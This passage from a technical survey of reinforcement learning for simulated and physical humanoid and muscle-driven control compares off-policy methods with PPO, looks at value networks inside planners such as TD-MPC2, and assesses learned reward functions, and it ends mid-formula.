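FastTD3 collects experience from between 128 and 4,096 simulated robots at once. TD3's policy is deterministic, so it explores only by adding noise to its actions. Seo and colleagues suggest that differences between the parallel simulations compensate for this by making the data more varied. Each update uses a batch of 32,768 steps, compared with a few hundred in most earlier off-policy methods. Because there are few updates per new step, a small batch would leave much of the data unused. A large batch makes each update slower but often shortens training overall.

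FastTD3 uses a categorical critic and networks with three hidden layers and no internal normalisation. Seo and colleagues found that adding layer normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slowed training without a significant gain. More updates per step reduced the experience FastTD3 needed but lengthened training.

FastTD3 solved a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one A100 graphics card. Earlier algorithms had failed to solve many of the benchmark's tasks in 48 hours. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, because Seo and colleagues took most of the older results from the benchmark's repository and interpolated the timing from the 48-hour length of each run. Part of the speed-up came from lower-precision arithmetic and compiled code, which together made FastTD3's training up to 70% faster. Xue and colleagues measured 22.3 hours of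 training on nine tasks for FastDSAC, the variant that distributes noise unevenly between joints, compared with 20.2 hours for FastTD3 on the same computer.

FastTD3 also learned humanoid walking faster than PPO, especially on rough terrain. Those comparisons used rewards tuned for PPO, and with these rewards FastTD3 could produce a gait unfit for a real robot. Seo and colleagues used a different reward to train a policy that they transferred to a physical Booster T1 humanoid. The policy controlled 12 joints while the arms and waist stayed fixed.

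### Normalised and larger critics

A larger critic can represent values more precisely, but bootstrapping can amplify its errors more. Several methods made larger critics trainable through normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a steady range.

CrossQ (Bhatt et al., 2024) added batch normalisation to soft actor-critic. Batch normalisation subtracts each internal feature's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Recorded actions and the policy's new actions have different averages, so normalising them separately would make the critic's predictions and targets inconsistent. CrossQ puts both through the network in a single batch, which allowed much wider layers.

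BRO, introduced by Nauman and colleagues in the same year, used a larger critic with residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales each example's features independently of the rest of the batch. SimbaV2 (2025) went further by keeping both features and weights at a fixed length, and it also rescaled rewards to fit the range of a categorical critic.

Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *XQC*, asked why some of these designs learn faster. They measured the curvature of the critic's loss, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move in different directions. The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. If a loss has curvatures of 100 and 1, a learning rate of 0.01 suits the steep direction but removes only 1% of the error in the shallow direction per update, so halving that error takes 69 updates. If the curvatures are 10 and 1, a learning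 rate of 0.1 can be used, and halving it takes seven updates. The optimisers used in practice partly compensate for this by adjusting their step sizes.

The researchers trained 12 critic designs on a simulated trotting dog with 38 commands. Designs with lower condition numbers tended to earn higher returns, and the best combined three components:

- *Batch normalisation* gave lower condition numbers than layer normalisation or none.
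- *A categorical critic trained by cross-entropy* limits the gradient. With a squared error, a target that is 1,000 too high produces a gradient of 1,000 on the prediction. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the network's outputs never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$.
- *Weight normalisation* resets each layer's weights to a fixed length after every update. Weights otherwise tend to grow, and the same update then changes them proportionally less, so the network gradually stops learning.

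XQC combines these components in a critic with four hidden layers of 512 units. On 55 tasks, including 14 from HumanoidBench and 10 with muscle-driven limbs, it matched SimbaV2's sample efficiency with about 4.5 times fewer parameters and a fifth of the computation. It also trained 60% faster on a simulated humanoid. Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation reduced performance most, and replacing the cross-entropy loss with a squared error had the second-largest effect.

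The link between curvature and learning speed is less certain than the performance results. The evidence for it comes mainly from 12 designs and one task, and each component could also help for another reason. Palenicek and colleagues don't compare the critics' predictions with actual returns, so XQC's faster learning doesn't show that its values are more accurate.

### FlashSAC

FlashSAC combines normalised critics with parallel simulation. Kim and colleagues started from the observation that, in supervised learning with a fixed computing budget, a large model trained with large batches and few updates can improve faster than a small model updated frequently.

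Their actor and critic use a six-layer network of 2.5 million parameters, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 million in standard off-policy methods. They make 2 updates for every 1,024 new steps, or about 98,000 updates in a run of 50 million steps, compared with 50 million at one update per step. The main text gives the figure of 1,024 steps, but an appendix table lists 2 updates per 2,048 steps. In the team's tests, larger networks, larger batches and fewer updates all shortened training.

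The replay buffer holds 10 million steps, ten times the usual size, so that rare situations stay available for longer. A buffer of 50 million steps slowed learning because updates sampled recent, better behaviour less often, though it sometimes led to slightly higher final returns.

FlashSAC keeps the large critic stable by limiting three quantities:

After each update, the algorithm rescales every weight vector to length 1, as in XQC. Kim and colleagues found that this added little to performance in their main ablation, but they kept it because it helped when data was scarce.

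The network applies batch normalisation before each nonlinear step, with current and next states in one batch, as in CrossQ. Before the final output, it divides its features by their root mean square, so features of 3 and 4 become 0.85 and 1.13, as do features of 300 and 400. An unfamiliar action therefore can't raise the predicted value just by producing very large features, although it can still produce a misleading pattern of features.

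*Gradients.* The categorical critic limits the gradient from any one target, as in XQC. Residual connections help gradients pass through the layers without vanishing.

Kim and colleagues added these components one at a time to a plain network. The condition number fell with each addition, and performance on two robot-hand tasks and two G1 walking tasks generally improved. They did not measure the error of the predicted values, so these results are evidence only about the stability of training.

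FlashSAC also changes exploration in two ways. It sets the target entropy from a standard deviation of 0.15 per command, which gives about −14 for 29 commands, compared with −29 under the usual rule. It also holds each random disturbance for a random number of steps $k$, up to 16, so that the noise cancels less over time. The probability of each $k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$, so roughly 60% of disturbances last one step and a few last much longer. Without this repetition, the policies learned more slowly and reached lower scores.

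### FlashSAC against PPO

Kim and colleagues tested FlashSAC on over 60 tasks in what they count as 10 simulators. Their main comparison with PPO covers 25 tasks that run on GPUs. They trained FlashSAC for 50 million steps and PPO for 200 million, and PPO used about three times as much computation.

PPO nearly matched FlashSAC on the 15 tasks with grippers and four-legged robots, which take 6 to 12 commands. FlashSAC reached clearly higher returns in less time on the 10 tasks with robot hands and humanoids, which take 16 to 37. This is consistent with data reuse becoming more valuable as the number of commands grows, but the second group also has more complicated contacts and balance problems, which could also explain the difference.

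One possible cause is the variety of the data. Kim and colleagues trained FlashSAC on a robot hand for a million steps, then collected another million steps using only the finished policy. The data stored during training covered a much wider range of finger commands and object positions than the data from the finished policy. The researchers suggest that PPO performs worse on such tasks because it learns only from the narrower data that a single policy produces.

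The benchmark times are partly estimates, because Kim and colleagues measured simulation time separately for each task but update time on only one representative task, and reused that figure for the others. This should matter little when one method is several times faster than another, but it makes small differences in time unreliable.

They also trained walking policies for the G1 and ran them on the physical robot:

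| Terrain | FlashSAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | About 20 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Stairs | About 4 hours | Nearly 20 hours |

The robot climbed 15 cm stairs without cameras. The simulated stairs were up to 23 cm high and had narrower steps, so the test stairs were unfamiliar but not necessarily harder. Kim and colleagues describe the walking as stable but don't report how many trials they ran or how often the robot fell.

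The two controllers had different reward weights, so the training times reflect both the algorithm and its reward. If the robot walks 0.5 m/s too slowly, for example, the velocity term is 0.04 in FlashSAC's reward and 0.55 in PPO's. PPO's version gives more guidance early in training, but other terms differ too, and nobody has tested how much each difference affects training time. The speed-up of five to nine times is therefore good evidence that off-policy training can be practical for humanoids, but weak evidence about how much of the gain comes from the algorithm.

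### Walking in 15 minutes

Seo and colleagues' first version of FastSAC, which applied FastTD3's recipe to soft actor-critic, was unstable and slower than FastTD3. Several of them later improved it. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used both methods to train walking policies that control all the joints of a G1 or a Booster T1, using one RTX 4090 graphics card.

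The new version of FastSAC added layer normalisation and started with much less randomness. It also bounded each joint's commands according to the distance between the joint's default position and its limits, because too wide a range lets early exploration move the joints wildly.

The reward has fewer than ten terms, while humanoid rewards often have more than 20. It covers commanded velocity, foot height, posture, foot orientation, staying upright and smooth commands. The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up longer, so they don't discourage early attempts to move. During training, the simulator varied friction, masses and motor response and pushed the robots at random. Policies from this project ran on both physical robots.

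FastSAC and FastTD3 learned to follow velocity commands much faster than PPO, which struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds. The learning curves show only the reward for following the commanded forward and sideways velocity, so they don't measure how smoothly or efficiently the controllers walked. The 15-minute figure applies only to walking. Training policies to imitate recorded human movement took four L40S graphics cards and 16,384 simulated robots. A physical G1 running one of these policies performed a dance lasting more than two minutes.

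More updates per step usually shortened training in this project but lengthened it for the original FastTD3 and for FlashSAC. The researchers point to slow simulation on uneven ground, which makes new data slow to collect, while extra updates on old data take comparatively little time. The update-to-data ratio that minimizes training time therefore depends on the simulator as well as the algorithm.

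### The minimum or the average of two critics

The two projects also reached different conclusions about how to combine the predictions of a pair of critics. The original FastTD3 generally did better with the minimum, while the 15-minute controllers did better with the average.

Layer normalisation may explain the difference, since only the later version of FastTD3 used it. Both papers cite Nauman and colleagues, who found that the average works better in combination with layer normalisation. If normalisation already keeps predictions for unfamiliar actions from growing too large, taking the minimum may mainly add underestimation. Without normalisation, overestimation may be the greater problem, and taking the minimum would then help.

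This explanation reconciles the results, but neither project tested it fully. The earlier project used FastTD3, and the later one published its comparison for FastSAC on a G1 on rough terrain, so the algorithm and the settings changed along with the normalisation. A proper test would train with the minimum and with the average, each with and without normalisation, and compare predicted values with actual returns. FlashSAC doesn't settle the question because, although its critic is heavily normalised, it builds on the standard formula with the minimum and its ablations don't include the average.

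### Where PPO remains faster

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) obtained a less favourable result for off-policy training. They trained soft actor-critic on five four-legged robots and two humanoids in simulation on rough terrain, and kept the reward functions engineers had designed for PPO. They used no layer normalisation in the critics and took the minimum of the critics' estimates, as in the original FastTD3.

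They traced earlier failures of soft actor-critic in parallel simulation to three causes. The first was too much randomness at the start, which they corrected with limits based on the joints and a small initial standard deviation of 0.15.

The second was the treatment of time limits. If a robot receives a reward of 2 at every step and could walk indefinitely, the value of each state is about 66.7 with $\gamma = 0.97$. But if the episode reaches its time limit and the algorithm treats this as a fall, the target for the last step is only 2. PPO can estimate the missing value right away because it uses the data immediately. A replay buffer has to store the robot's last observation before the reset, so that training can recompute the value with the current critic and policy each time it uses that step.

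The third cause was that rewards took too long to influence earlier predictions. Sabatini and colleagues use five recorded rewards in each target before adding the critic's prediction:

$$y = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^4 r_{t+4} + \gamma^5 \bar{Q}(s_{t+5},a')$$

Information about a fall can then move back five steps per round of updates instead of one. But an older policy chose the actions in between, so the target is slightly wrong for the current policy.

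With these changes, soft actor-critic matched PPO's return on the four-legged robots and exceeded it on the humanoids, but it took considerably longer. Sabatini and colleagues say this is because it needed larger networks, more updates, separate updates for the actor and critic, and a learning rate several times lower. Results also varied more between runs, and high returns on the G1 did not always mean natural movement.

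These findings conflict with the faster training that Kim and colleagues and Seo and colleagues report. The update-to-data ratio alone doesn't explain the disagreement. FlashSAC makes about twice as many updates per new step as the method of Sabatini and colleagues, but each update processes a quarter as much data. The projects also differ in rewards, graphics cards, software and network design. PPO is still the most common choice for parallel simulation and for imitating human movement, according to *QTOP* (2026).

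Sabatini and colleagues think the main benefit of soft actor-critic is that a robot could keep learning after deployment with the same algorithm that trained it in simulation, without needing thousands of copies of itself. They have not yet tested this on hardware. Kim and colleagues ran their policies on a physical G1 robot but did not train them further on it.

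## Value networks inside planners

The controllers described so far use the value network (the critic) only during training and run only the actor on the robot. A planner also uses the value network at every control step. It simulates possible sequences of commands and uses the network to estimate how good the final state of each one is, so an error in the estimate can directly change the robot's next movement. Nearly all the evidence on such planners comes from simulated bodies with hand-written rewards.

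### Simulating a few steps and estimating the rest

Model predictive control (MPC) chooses actions by looking ahead with a model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. With a learned value at the end of the horizon, it repeats four steps:

1. Propose many candidate sequences of $H$ actions.
2. Simulate each sequence with the model and add up its discounted rewards.
3. Add $\gamma^H$ times the value of the last simulated state.
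4. Execute the first action of the best sequence, read the sensors and start again.

The score of a sequence is therefore

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H \hat{V}(s_H)$$

Suppose a robot that walks steadily earns a reward of 2 per time step, which gives it a value of 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A plan of three steady steps scores 200, with 5.9 from the rewards and 194.1 from the discounted value of the last state. A three-step lunge earns 3 per step but ends in a stumble with a true value of 20, so its correct score is about 28. The planner picks the lunge only if the critic assigns the stumble a value above 197. If the plan covered 50 steps, or one second at 50 steps per second, the simulation would include the fall and the critic would not have to predict it.

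### What an error in the value can cost

Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, give a bound on this damage for a planner with an exact model. If $\epsilon$ is the largest error of $\hat{V}$ in any state, measured against the value of the best possible policy, the planner's return falls short of the best return by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^H\epsilon}{1-\gamma^H}$$

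The bound comes from comparing the best plan with the one the planner chooses. The critic may underestimate the value of the best plan's last state by $\epsilon$ and overestimate that of the chosen plan's last state by $\epsilon$. The scores discount both errors by a factor of $\gamma^H$, so the chosen plan can be worse by up to $2\gamma^H\epsilon$. If the robot carries out the whole plan before replanning, the next loss comes $H$ steps later and is discounted by another factor of $\gamma^H$. The bound is the sum of these losses.

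But MPC normally replans after one action, and then the formula does not hold. The robot can lose up to $2\gamma^H\epsilon$ at every step, for a total of $2\gamma^H\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose the critic overestimates the value of the state reached by one wasted step followed by $H-1$ useful ones. The planner then always plans to waste the first step and do well afterwards. Because it replans after each step, it wastes every one.

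| Horizon at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Weight of the last state's value | Largest loss, whole plan executed | Largest loss, replanning at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H = 1$ | 0.99 | $198\,\epsilon$ | $198\,\epsilon$ |
| $H = 3$ | 0.97 | $65\,\epsilon$ | $194\,\epsilon$ |
| $H = 50$ | 0.61 | $3\,\epsilon$ | $121\,\epsilon$ |

The often-quoted fall from $65\,\epsilon$ to $3\,\epsilon$ therefore greatly overstates how much a long horizon is guaranteed to help an ordinary planner. These bounds also describe the worst case. If the critic in the walking example is wrong by at most 2, or 1% of the true value, the bound on lost return when replanning at every step is 388 with a three-step horizon and 242 with a 50-step horizon. A robot whose rewards are never negative can't lose more than the 200 it could have earned, so neither bound guarantees anything.

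### Why a learned model favours short plans

Lowrey and colleagues used the simulator itself as their planner's model. A learned model makes small errors, which carry forward because each step starts from the previous step's prediction. Suppose each step adds 1 mm of error to the body's predicted position and existing errors grow by 10% per step, as they might when a robot is tipping over. The prediction is off by about 3 mm after three steps and by more than a metre after 50.

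*TD-M(PC)²* adds model error to the bound. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the largest share of probability that the model gives to the wrong next states, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $V_{\max}$ the largest value. The model's contribution to the error in one plan's score is then at most

$$C = \epsilon_m\left(H\gamma^H V_{\max} + R_{\max}\sum_{k=1}^{H-1} k\,\gamma^k\right)$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, where $V_{\max}$ is 100 times $R_{\max}$, the model-error term is about 13 times larger for 50 steps than for three. The paper's full bound divides by $1-\gamma^H$, which exactly cancels this growth, but that division applies only to a robot that executes whole plans. If the robot replans at every step, the model-error term still grows 13-fold, while the value-error term shrinks by only 38%. If the critic's error is 5% of the largest possible value, going from three steps to 50 improves the guarantee only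 when $\epsilon_m$ is below 0.05%.

Long plans are also harder to search. For a humanoid with 61 commands per step, a three-step plan has 183 numbers and a 50-step plan has 3,050. The more plans the search tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores well only because of errors in the model.

### TD-MPC2

The best-known planner of this kind is TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) introduced in *TD-MPC2*. It learns five components together:

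- An encoder turns the sensor readings into a latent state, a shorter list of numbers.
- A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
- A reward network predicts the reward for that step.
- Five critics predict the return that follows a latent state and an action.
- A policy network proposes actions that the critics rate highly.

The dynamics network is trained to match the encoder's output for the actual next state, so it never has to reproduce the sensor readings. The other losses make the latent state useful for predicting rewards and returns. The reward network is a learned reward in the sense of the earlier sections, but its labels come from the simulator's formula, so they contain no human mistakes.

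TD-MPC2 plans with model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It draws action sequences from a normal distribution that has a separate mean and standard deviation for each command at each step. It then scores the sequences and recomputes the means and standard deviations, giving more weight to high-scoring sequences. It repeats this a fixed number of times. Some of the sequences come from the policy network, and the search starts from the previous step's solution, shifted by one step.

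Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks with up to 39 commands, including control of a muscle-driven hand. With one set of hyperparameters, it learned from less data than soft actor-critic and DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a learned model without planning at run time. However, it failed to learn many of the locomotion tasks in HumanoidBench, where the humanoids take 61 commands.

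### The planner gathers the data, but the critic rates the policy

*TD-M(PC)²* attributes these failures to a mismatch between two sets of actions. The planner controls the robot, so the replay buffer contains the planner's actions, but the critics' targets use the action that the policy network would take in the next state. For example, the policy might choose a lunge that would make the robot fall, and the critics might overestimate the lunge's value. In ordinary soft actor-critic, the policy would soon try the lunge, and the fall would correct the estimate. In TD-MPC2, the planner may find a better action within its roughly three simulated steps. The robot then never lunges, so the overestimate stays in the targets and spreads to earlier states.

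The paper compared the critics' predictions with the average discounted return of 100 episodes in which the policy network acted without the planner.

| Task | Commands | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 38 | 231% |
| H1 humanoid with hands, slide | 61 | 746% |
| H1 humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

The last figure means that the critics predicted more than 22 times the return that the policy earned. The ratio may be so high partly because the policy earned very little. For example, if a policy that keeps falling has a return of 5 and the critics predict 113, the error of 108 is 2,160% of the return. The same error would be 216% of a return of 50. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much the critics' absolute errors grow with the number of commands. Four tasks are also too few to separate the effect of the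 number of commands from the effects of other differences between the bodies.

The proposed remedy changes fewer than ten lines of code. The algorithm stores the planner's distribution over actions, $\mu$, with each step, and the policy's loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + \beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\big]$$

The last term penalizes actions that the planner would rarely have taken, so the critics' targets mostly involve actions like those in the buffer. This greatly reduced overestimation on all four tasks. On HumanoidBench's locomotion tasks, the average return after 2 million steps was more than twice TD-MPC2's. The gain on simpler bodies was small and came mostly from the dog. In tests on the trotting dog and the running humanoid, a policy that imitated the planner and ignored the critics did almost as well. On these tasks, staying close to the data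 seems to matter more than refining the policy with the critic's gradient.

Other groups have since tried similar remedies. BMPC trains the policy to imitate the planner, and BOOM gives more weight to imitating actions to which the critic assigns high values. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) introduces PL-MPC, which plans three steps ahead, and compares it with both methods. The table gives average returns on five of 13 humanoid tasks.

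| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | BOOM | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 891 | 651 | 928 | 922 | 911 |
| Run | 196 | 358 | 596 | 852 | 658 |
| Slide | 210 | 498 | 858 | 902 | 910 |
| Hurdle | 86 | 165 | 331 | 199 | 466 |
| Balance, hard version | 102 | 104 | 102 | 98 | 387 |

All the methods that tie the policy to the planner beat TD-MPC2 at running and on the slide, which supports the diagnosis. The comparison somewhat favors these methods, because they trained for 3 million steps, while the TD-MPC2 scores come from published runs of 2 million. On the hard balancing task, tying the policy to the planner made no difference by itself.

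PL-MPC also lowers the value at the end of a plan when the critics' predictions differ. It subtracts their standard deviation $u$, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 0.5 that rises when $u$ is unusually large. If $u$ is typically 20, with a spread of 5, the planner subtracts 5 when $u$ is 20 and 13 when $u$ is 30. Without this penalty, the average return fell from 387 to 206 on the hard balancing task and from 466 to 296 on hurdles. These drops are only weak evidence that the penalty helps, because each version had three runs and the full method's returns had standard deviations of 255 and 200. Boyalakuntla and colleagues did not compare predicted values with returns, so the penalty may have helped without making the values more accurate.

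They also ran two trained controllers on a physical arm with seven joints, which had to fit a wrench over a nut. PL-MPC succeeded in 74% of 31 trials and TD-M(PC)² in 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Testing the policy's actions in the model

An algorithm can also generate data about what the policy would do, rather than keep the policy close to existing data. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, began by measuring how well a critic performs without such data. They trained TD3 on a simulated walking dog and held out some recorded steps. They also reset the simulator to the held-out states and recorded what happened when the current policy chose the action. The critic's loss was higher on the held-out steps than on its training data, and higher still on the current policy's actions. Overestimation also increased with the number of updates per step.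 TD3 has no planner, so the mismatch between planner and policy adds to a problem that off-policy critics already have.

MAD-TD replaces 5% of each training batch with steps generated by a learned model similar to TD-MPC2's. Each generated step starts in a recorded state, the current policy chooses the action, and the model predicts the reward and next state. This removed the extra error on the policy's actions and the overestimation early in training. When the generated steps used random actions instead, the improvement in returns disappeared, so the benefit came from data about the current policy's actions rather than from more data. Smaller models helped less, and very small ones made the policy worse than using no generated data.

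The critic's loss in these tests compares predictions with bootstrapped targets, so a low loss is weaker evidence of accuracy than a close match with full returns. Voelcker and colleagues ran their main tests on dogs and humanoids with at most 38 commands, and when they planned, they looked only one step ahead. It is still unknown whether generated data would also correct the much larger errors on 61-command humanoids.

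### Planning for 700 muscles without a value network

*Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents MPC², a planner that controls the 700-muscle body MS-Human-700 without any training or learned value function. MPC² scores plans only by a hand-written cost over the next 0.3 seconds and uses the exact simulator as its model.

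MPC² uses MPPI to choose a target posture of 37 joint positions, rather than searching over muscle commands. The target stays fixed for the whole plan. A simple controller then works out the length each muscle would have in that posture. Muscles longer than their target length pull in proportion to the difference, and the others don't pull. The response is stronger for muscles with more leverage on the joints that have furthest to move. Each round of planning simulates 64 target postures. Ten of these are variations on the body's current posture rather than on the previous plan, which helps the planner react when the body starts to fall.

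The simulated body stood, walked ten metres, and crossed rough ground, slopes and stairs. It kept walking after the researchers disabled four muscles at the back of one leg. MPPI applied directly to the 700 muscles could keep the body standing but not make it walk, so the reduction to 37 numbers was essential for walking. Total muscle activation during walking was over 75% lower than with the muscle-grouping method DynSyn, although the cost function has no term for effort.

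Such a short plan works without a value network, probably because the cost already rates intermediate states well. It penalizes a low head, a tilted trunk and a centre of mass that is not above the feet, all of which come before a fall. In contrast, when Lowrey and colleagues tested a humanoid on getting up from the floor, a short-horizon planner without a value network made it sit up quickly but never found the movements that lead from sitting to standing. With a learned value function, the humanoid stood up consistently.

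MPC² produces a walking sequence within two minutes, while DynSyn needs at least a day of training. Planning is therefore much faster for trying out a new movement or cost function, and Wei, Zhuang and colleagues tested 100 versions of the cost function for kicking a ball in about five hours. Once trained, however, a policy needs only one pass through a network per step, whereas MPC² has to plan again every time the body moves. On a server with a high-end processor, the team slowed the simulated body to 20% of real time for walking, 10% for stairs and 1% for kicking so that planning could keep up. Running the same planner live would take a computer roughly five times as fast for walking and 100 times as fast for kicking. It would also require a model that matches the real body as closely as the planner's current model matches the simulated one.

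## Learned rewards on humanoids, hands and muscle models

The planner for the 700-muscle body used a hand-written cost function, as most controllers for bodies with many actuators do. A few projects have learned the reward for such a body, or part of it, and the risks depend on what they learned. A neural network that outputs the reward can greatly overrate unfamiliar behaviour, and nobody can find the mistake by reading its weights. Reward code written by a language model can omit part of the task, but an engineer can read it and add the missing term. Another approach trains a network to predict a reference motion and penalizes distance from it. That penalty can't fall below zero, so the main risk is that the network predicts an unhelpful motion.

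### Imitating a walk with 92 muscles

In 2024, Geiß and colleagues used GAIL, in which a discriminator network supplies the reward, to train a simulated body with 16 degrees of freedom and 92 muscles. They trained it to imitate recordings of one healthy man walking and running at constant speeds on a treadmill. The discriminator received 36 numbers describing joint angles and velocities and the height and velocity of the centre of mass.

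The policies' scores come from a formula that was not used in training. Each step earns $\exp(-(v-v^*)^2)$, where $v$ is the body's forward speed and $v^*$ is the speed in the recording, 1.25 m/s for walking and 2.5 m/s for running. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the maximum score is 1,000. A body that stood still throughout would score 210 on the walking task. The best walking policies scored 970, equivalent to completing a full episode with a constant speed error of about 0.17 m/s.

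Exploration was the main obstacle. The simulator limits every muscle command to the range from 0 to 1, but the policy samples commands from an unbounded normal distribution. If the distribution's mean drifts to 3 and its standard deviation is 0.5, practically every sample exceeds 1 and the muscle stays fully active. The policy still receives its training bonus for randomness, even though the muscle's activation hardly varies. For this reason, the policies in early runs switched muscles almost completely on or off.

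Such policies could still walk stably and imitate the recordings reasonably well, because the discriminator doesn't see the muscle commands.

The best version added a hand-written penalty for commands outside the allowed range and used Lattice's method of adding noise inside the policy network. It reached a walking score of 800 after 5 million steps, compared with about 20 million for ordinary noise. Running was harder, and although the best version improved on the other methods, its policy ran faster than the man in the recording.

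Geiß and colleagues trained every version 15 times, so the comparisons between exploration methods are fairly reliable. All versions used GAIL, however, so the study doesn't compare the learned reward with a hand-written one. It also doesn't include a relearning test.

Later projects imitated human movement with larger muscle models. *KINESIS* (Simos, Chiappa and Mathis, 2025) used 1.8 hours of recorded locomotion and controlled up to 290 muscles. The resulting muscle activity correlated well with electrical recordings from human muscles. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026) introduced an upper body with 126 muscles and a full body with 416. The full body's joint movements had an average correlation of 0.90 with measurements of people walking and running, but according to the paper, its muscle activity showed fundamental challenges in imitating movement alone. Motion imitation doesn't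 require a learned reward, because a formula can measure the distance from a recording. These results show progress in muscle control but are not evidence that learned rewards work.

### Reward code for 700 muscles

Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models*, developed MoVLR, a system that writes rewards for MS-Human-700, the body with 700 muscles. MoVLR trains no reward network. Its reward is a weighted sum of terms in code, such as the height of the centre of mass or its distance from the area supported by the feet. Each round has four steps:

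1. MPC², the planner described in the previous section, controls the body using the current reward.
2. A vision-language model compares a video of the result with the best earlier video, and the system keeps the reward that produced the better movement.
3. The vision-language model describes the remaining problems and suggests changes to the terms and weights.
4. A language model edits the code.

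The planner needs no training, so a round takes seven or eight minutes and a full run of 15 rounds takes about two hours. The Reward Design Agent, by comparison, needs 40 training runs for each humanoid task. On rough ground, MoVLR's early rewards gave most weight to height, speed and balance, while later ones gave more to foot placement, hip alignment and knee control.

Soedarmadji and colleagues compared walking rewards by the distance the body covered in 10 seconds, a measure that doesn't depend on the vision-language model. MoVLR's rewards led to longer walks than those of Eureka, which received text summaries instead of videos, and HARMON, which received four still images. MoVLR's rewards also led to smaller errors in pouring from a bottle and turning a cube.

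The comparison with human-written rewards is less clear. Soedarmadji and colleagues write in their results that MoVLR performs slightly below the human baseline, but in their conclusion they write that it consistently outperforms human-designed rewards. The sentence in the results also discusses a muscle-driven ostrich, so that claim may apply only to the ostrich. Without such a restriction, the two claims contradict each other.

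They also took the reward developed on flat ground and reused it elsewhere without changes:

| Setting | Distance with a reward refined there | Distance with the flat-ground reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 2.76 m | 2.41 m |
| Slope | 2.25 m | 1.99 m |
| Weakened leg muscles | 4.8 m | 5.12 m |

The reused reward kept almost 90% of the distance on rough and sloping ground. But all of these walks are slow. A pace of 2.76 metres in 10 seconds is less than a quarter of the walking speed that Geiß and colleagues set.

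This experiment resembles a relearning test, because the reward is frozen and the planner has no earlier training to build on. But MPC² makes short plans and searches only over postures, so it has little opportunity to find errors in the reward. Training a policy for millions of steps would search much more thoroughly. Soedarmadji and colleagues tried this once, using a MoVLR reward to train a bottle-pouring policy with the muscle-grouping method DynSyn. The policy learned to pour without further changes to the reward, but they give no success rate. They did not repeat the test for walking, where a policy would have more ways to exploit a term missing from the reward.

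### A predicted human motion for three robot hands

Singh, Abbeel and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion*, learned a reference motion. They trained a network on 1,000 recordings of people handling objects. From the last 16 positions of the fingertips and the shapes of the nearby objects, it predicts where a person's fingertips would be next. During reinforcement learning, the network receives the robot's fingertip positions instead, and the reward is

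$$r = -\lVert \hat{k}_{t+1} - k_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, r_{\text{task}}$$

Here $\hat{k}_{t+1}$ is the set of predicted fingertip positions, $k_{t+1}$ is the set of actual positions, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. If five fingertips are each 2 cm from their predicted positions, the first term is −0.002, and at 10 cm it is −0.05. The task term is hand-written and provides little guidance on how to perform the task. For lifting, it gives a reward only once the object is off the table and moving towards its target.

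The tests used three simulated hands with 12, 16 and 20 degrees of freedom, each on a seven-joint arm, so a controller that commands every joint would issue 19, 23 or 27 numbers per step. PPO learned nothing useful from the task term alone. With the predicted motion added, it performed about as well as with the detailed rewards engineers had written for the same tasks. It was somewhat worse at lifting and throwing an object, which nobody does in the recordings, and faster at picking one object out of a pile. These results are averages over three runs.

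Two other methods that used human recordings failed with the same task term. One trained a discriminator to compare the robot's fingertip movements with human ones, as in adversarial imitation. The other converted the recordings into robot movements and trained the policy partly to copy them. Both reached high success rates when Singh and colleagues gave them the engineers' detailed rewards. The experiment is therefore evidence that the predictor guides exploration better, but it doesn't show that discriminator rewards fail on robot hands in general.

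A predictor avoids one weakness of a discriminator because it doesn't change as the policy improves. But the policy can influence its own target. If the hand stops moving and the network then predicts that it will stay still, the penalty is zero even though the task isn't done, and only the task term discourages this. The predictor can also drift when its input doesn't look like human motion. Singh and colleagues found that it worked poorly on robot movements until they added random noise to the fingertip positions in its training data.

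They used the same frozen predictor for all three hands and trained each policy from random initial weights, then measured how often it completed the task. This meets the main conditions of a relearning test, although the hand-written task term also contributed to the result. They ran no experiments on physical robots.

### A reward network for the Unitree G1

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, trained a neural reward for the G1 humanoid and ran the resulting policy on the robot. The policy outputs 29 joint targets. The reward network receives the action and the full simulated state, including a map of the surrounding ground that the policy does not receive. The training signal comes from a hand-written reward for walking, without human demonstrations or comparisons.

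The method alternates between two optimisation problems, which is why its designers call it bilevel. In the lower one, PPO improves the policy using the learned reward. In the upper one, the algorithm changes the learned reward to increase

$$J_{\text{hand}} - \lambda\, d(A_{\text{learned}}, A_{\text{hand}})$$

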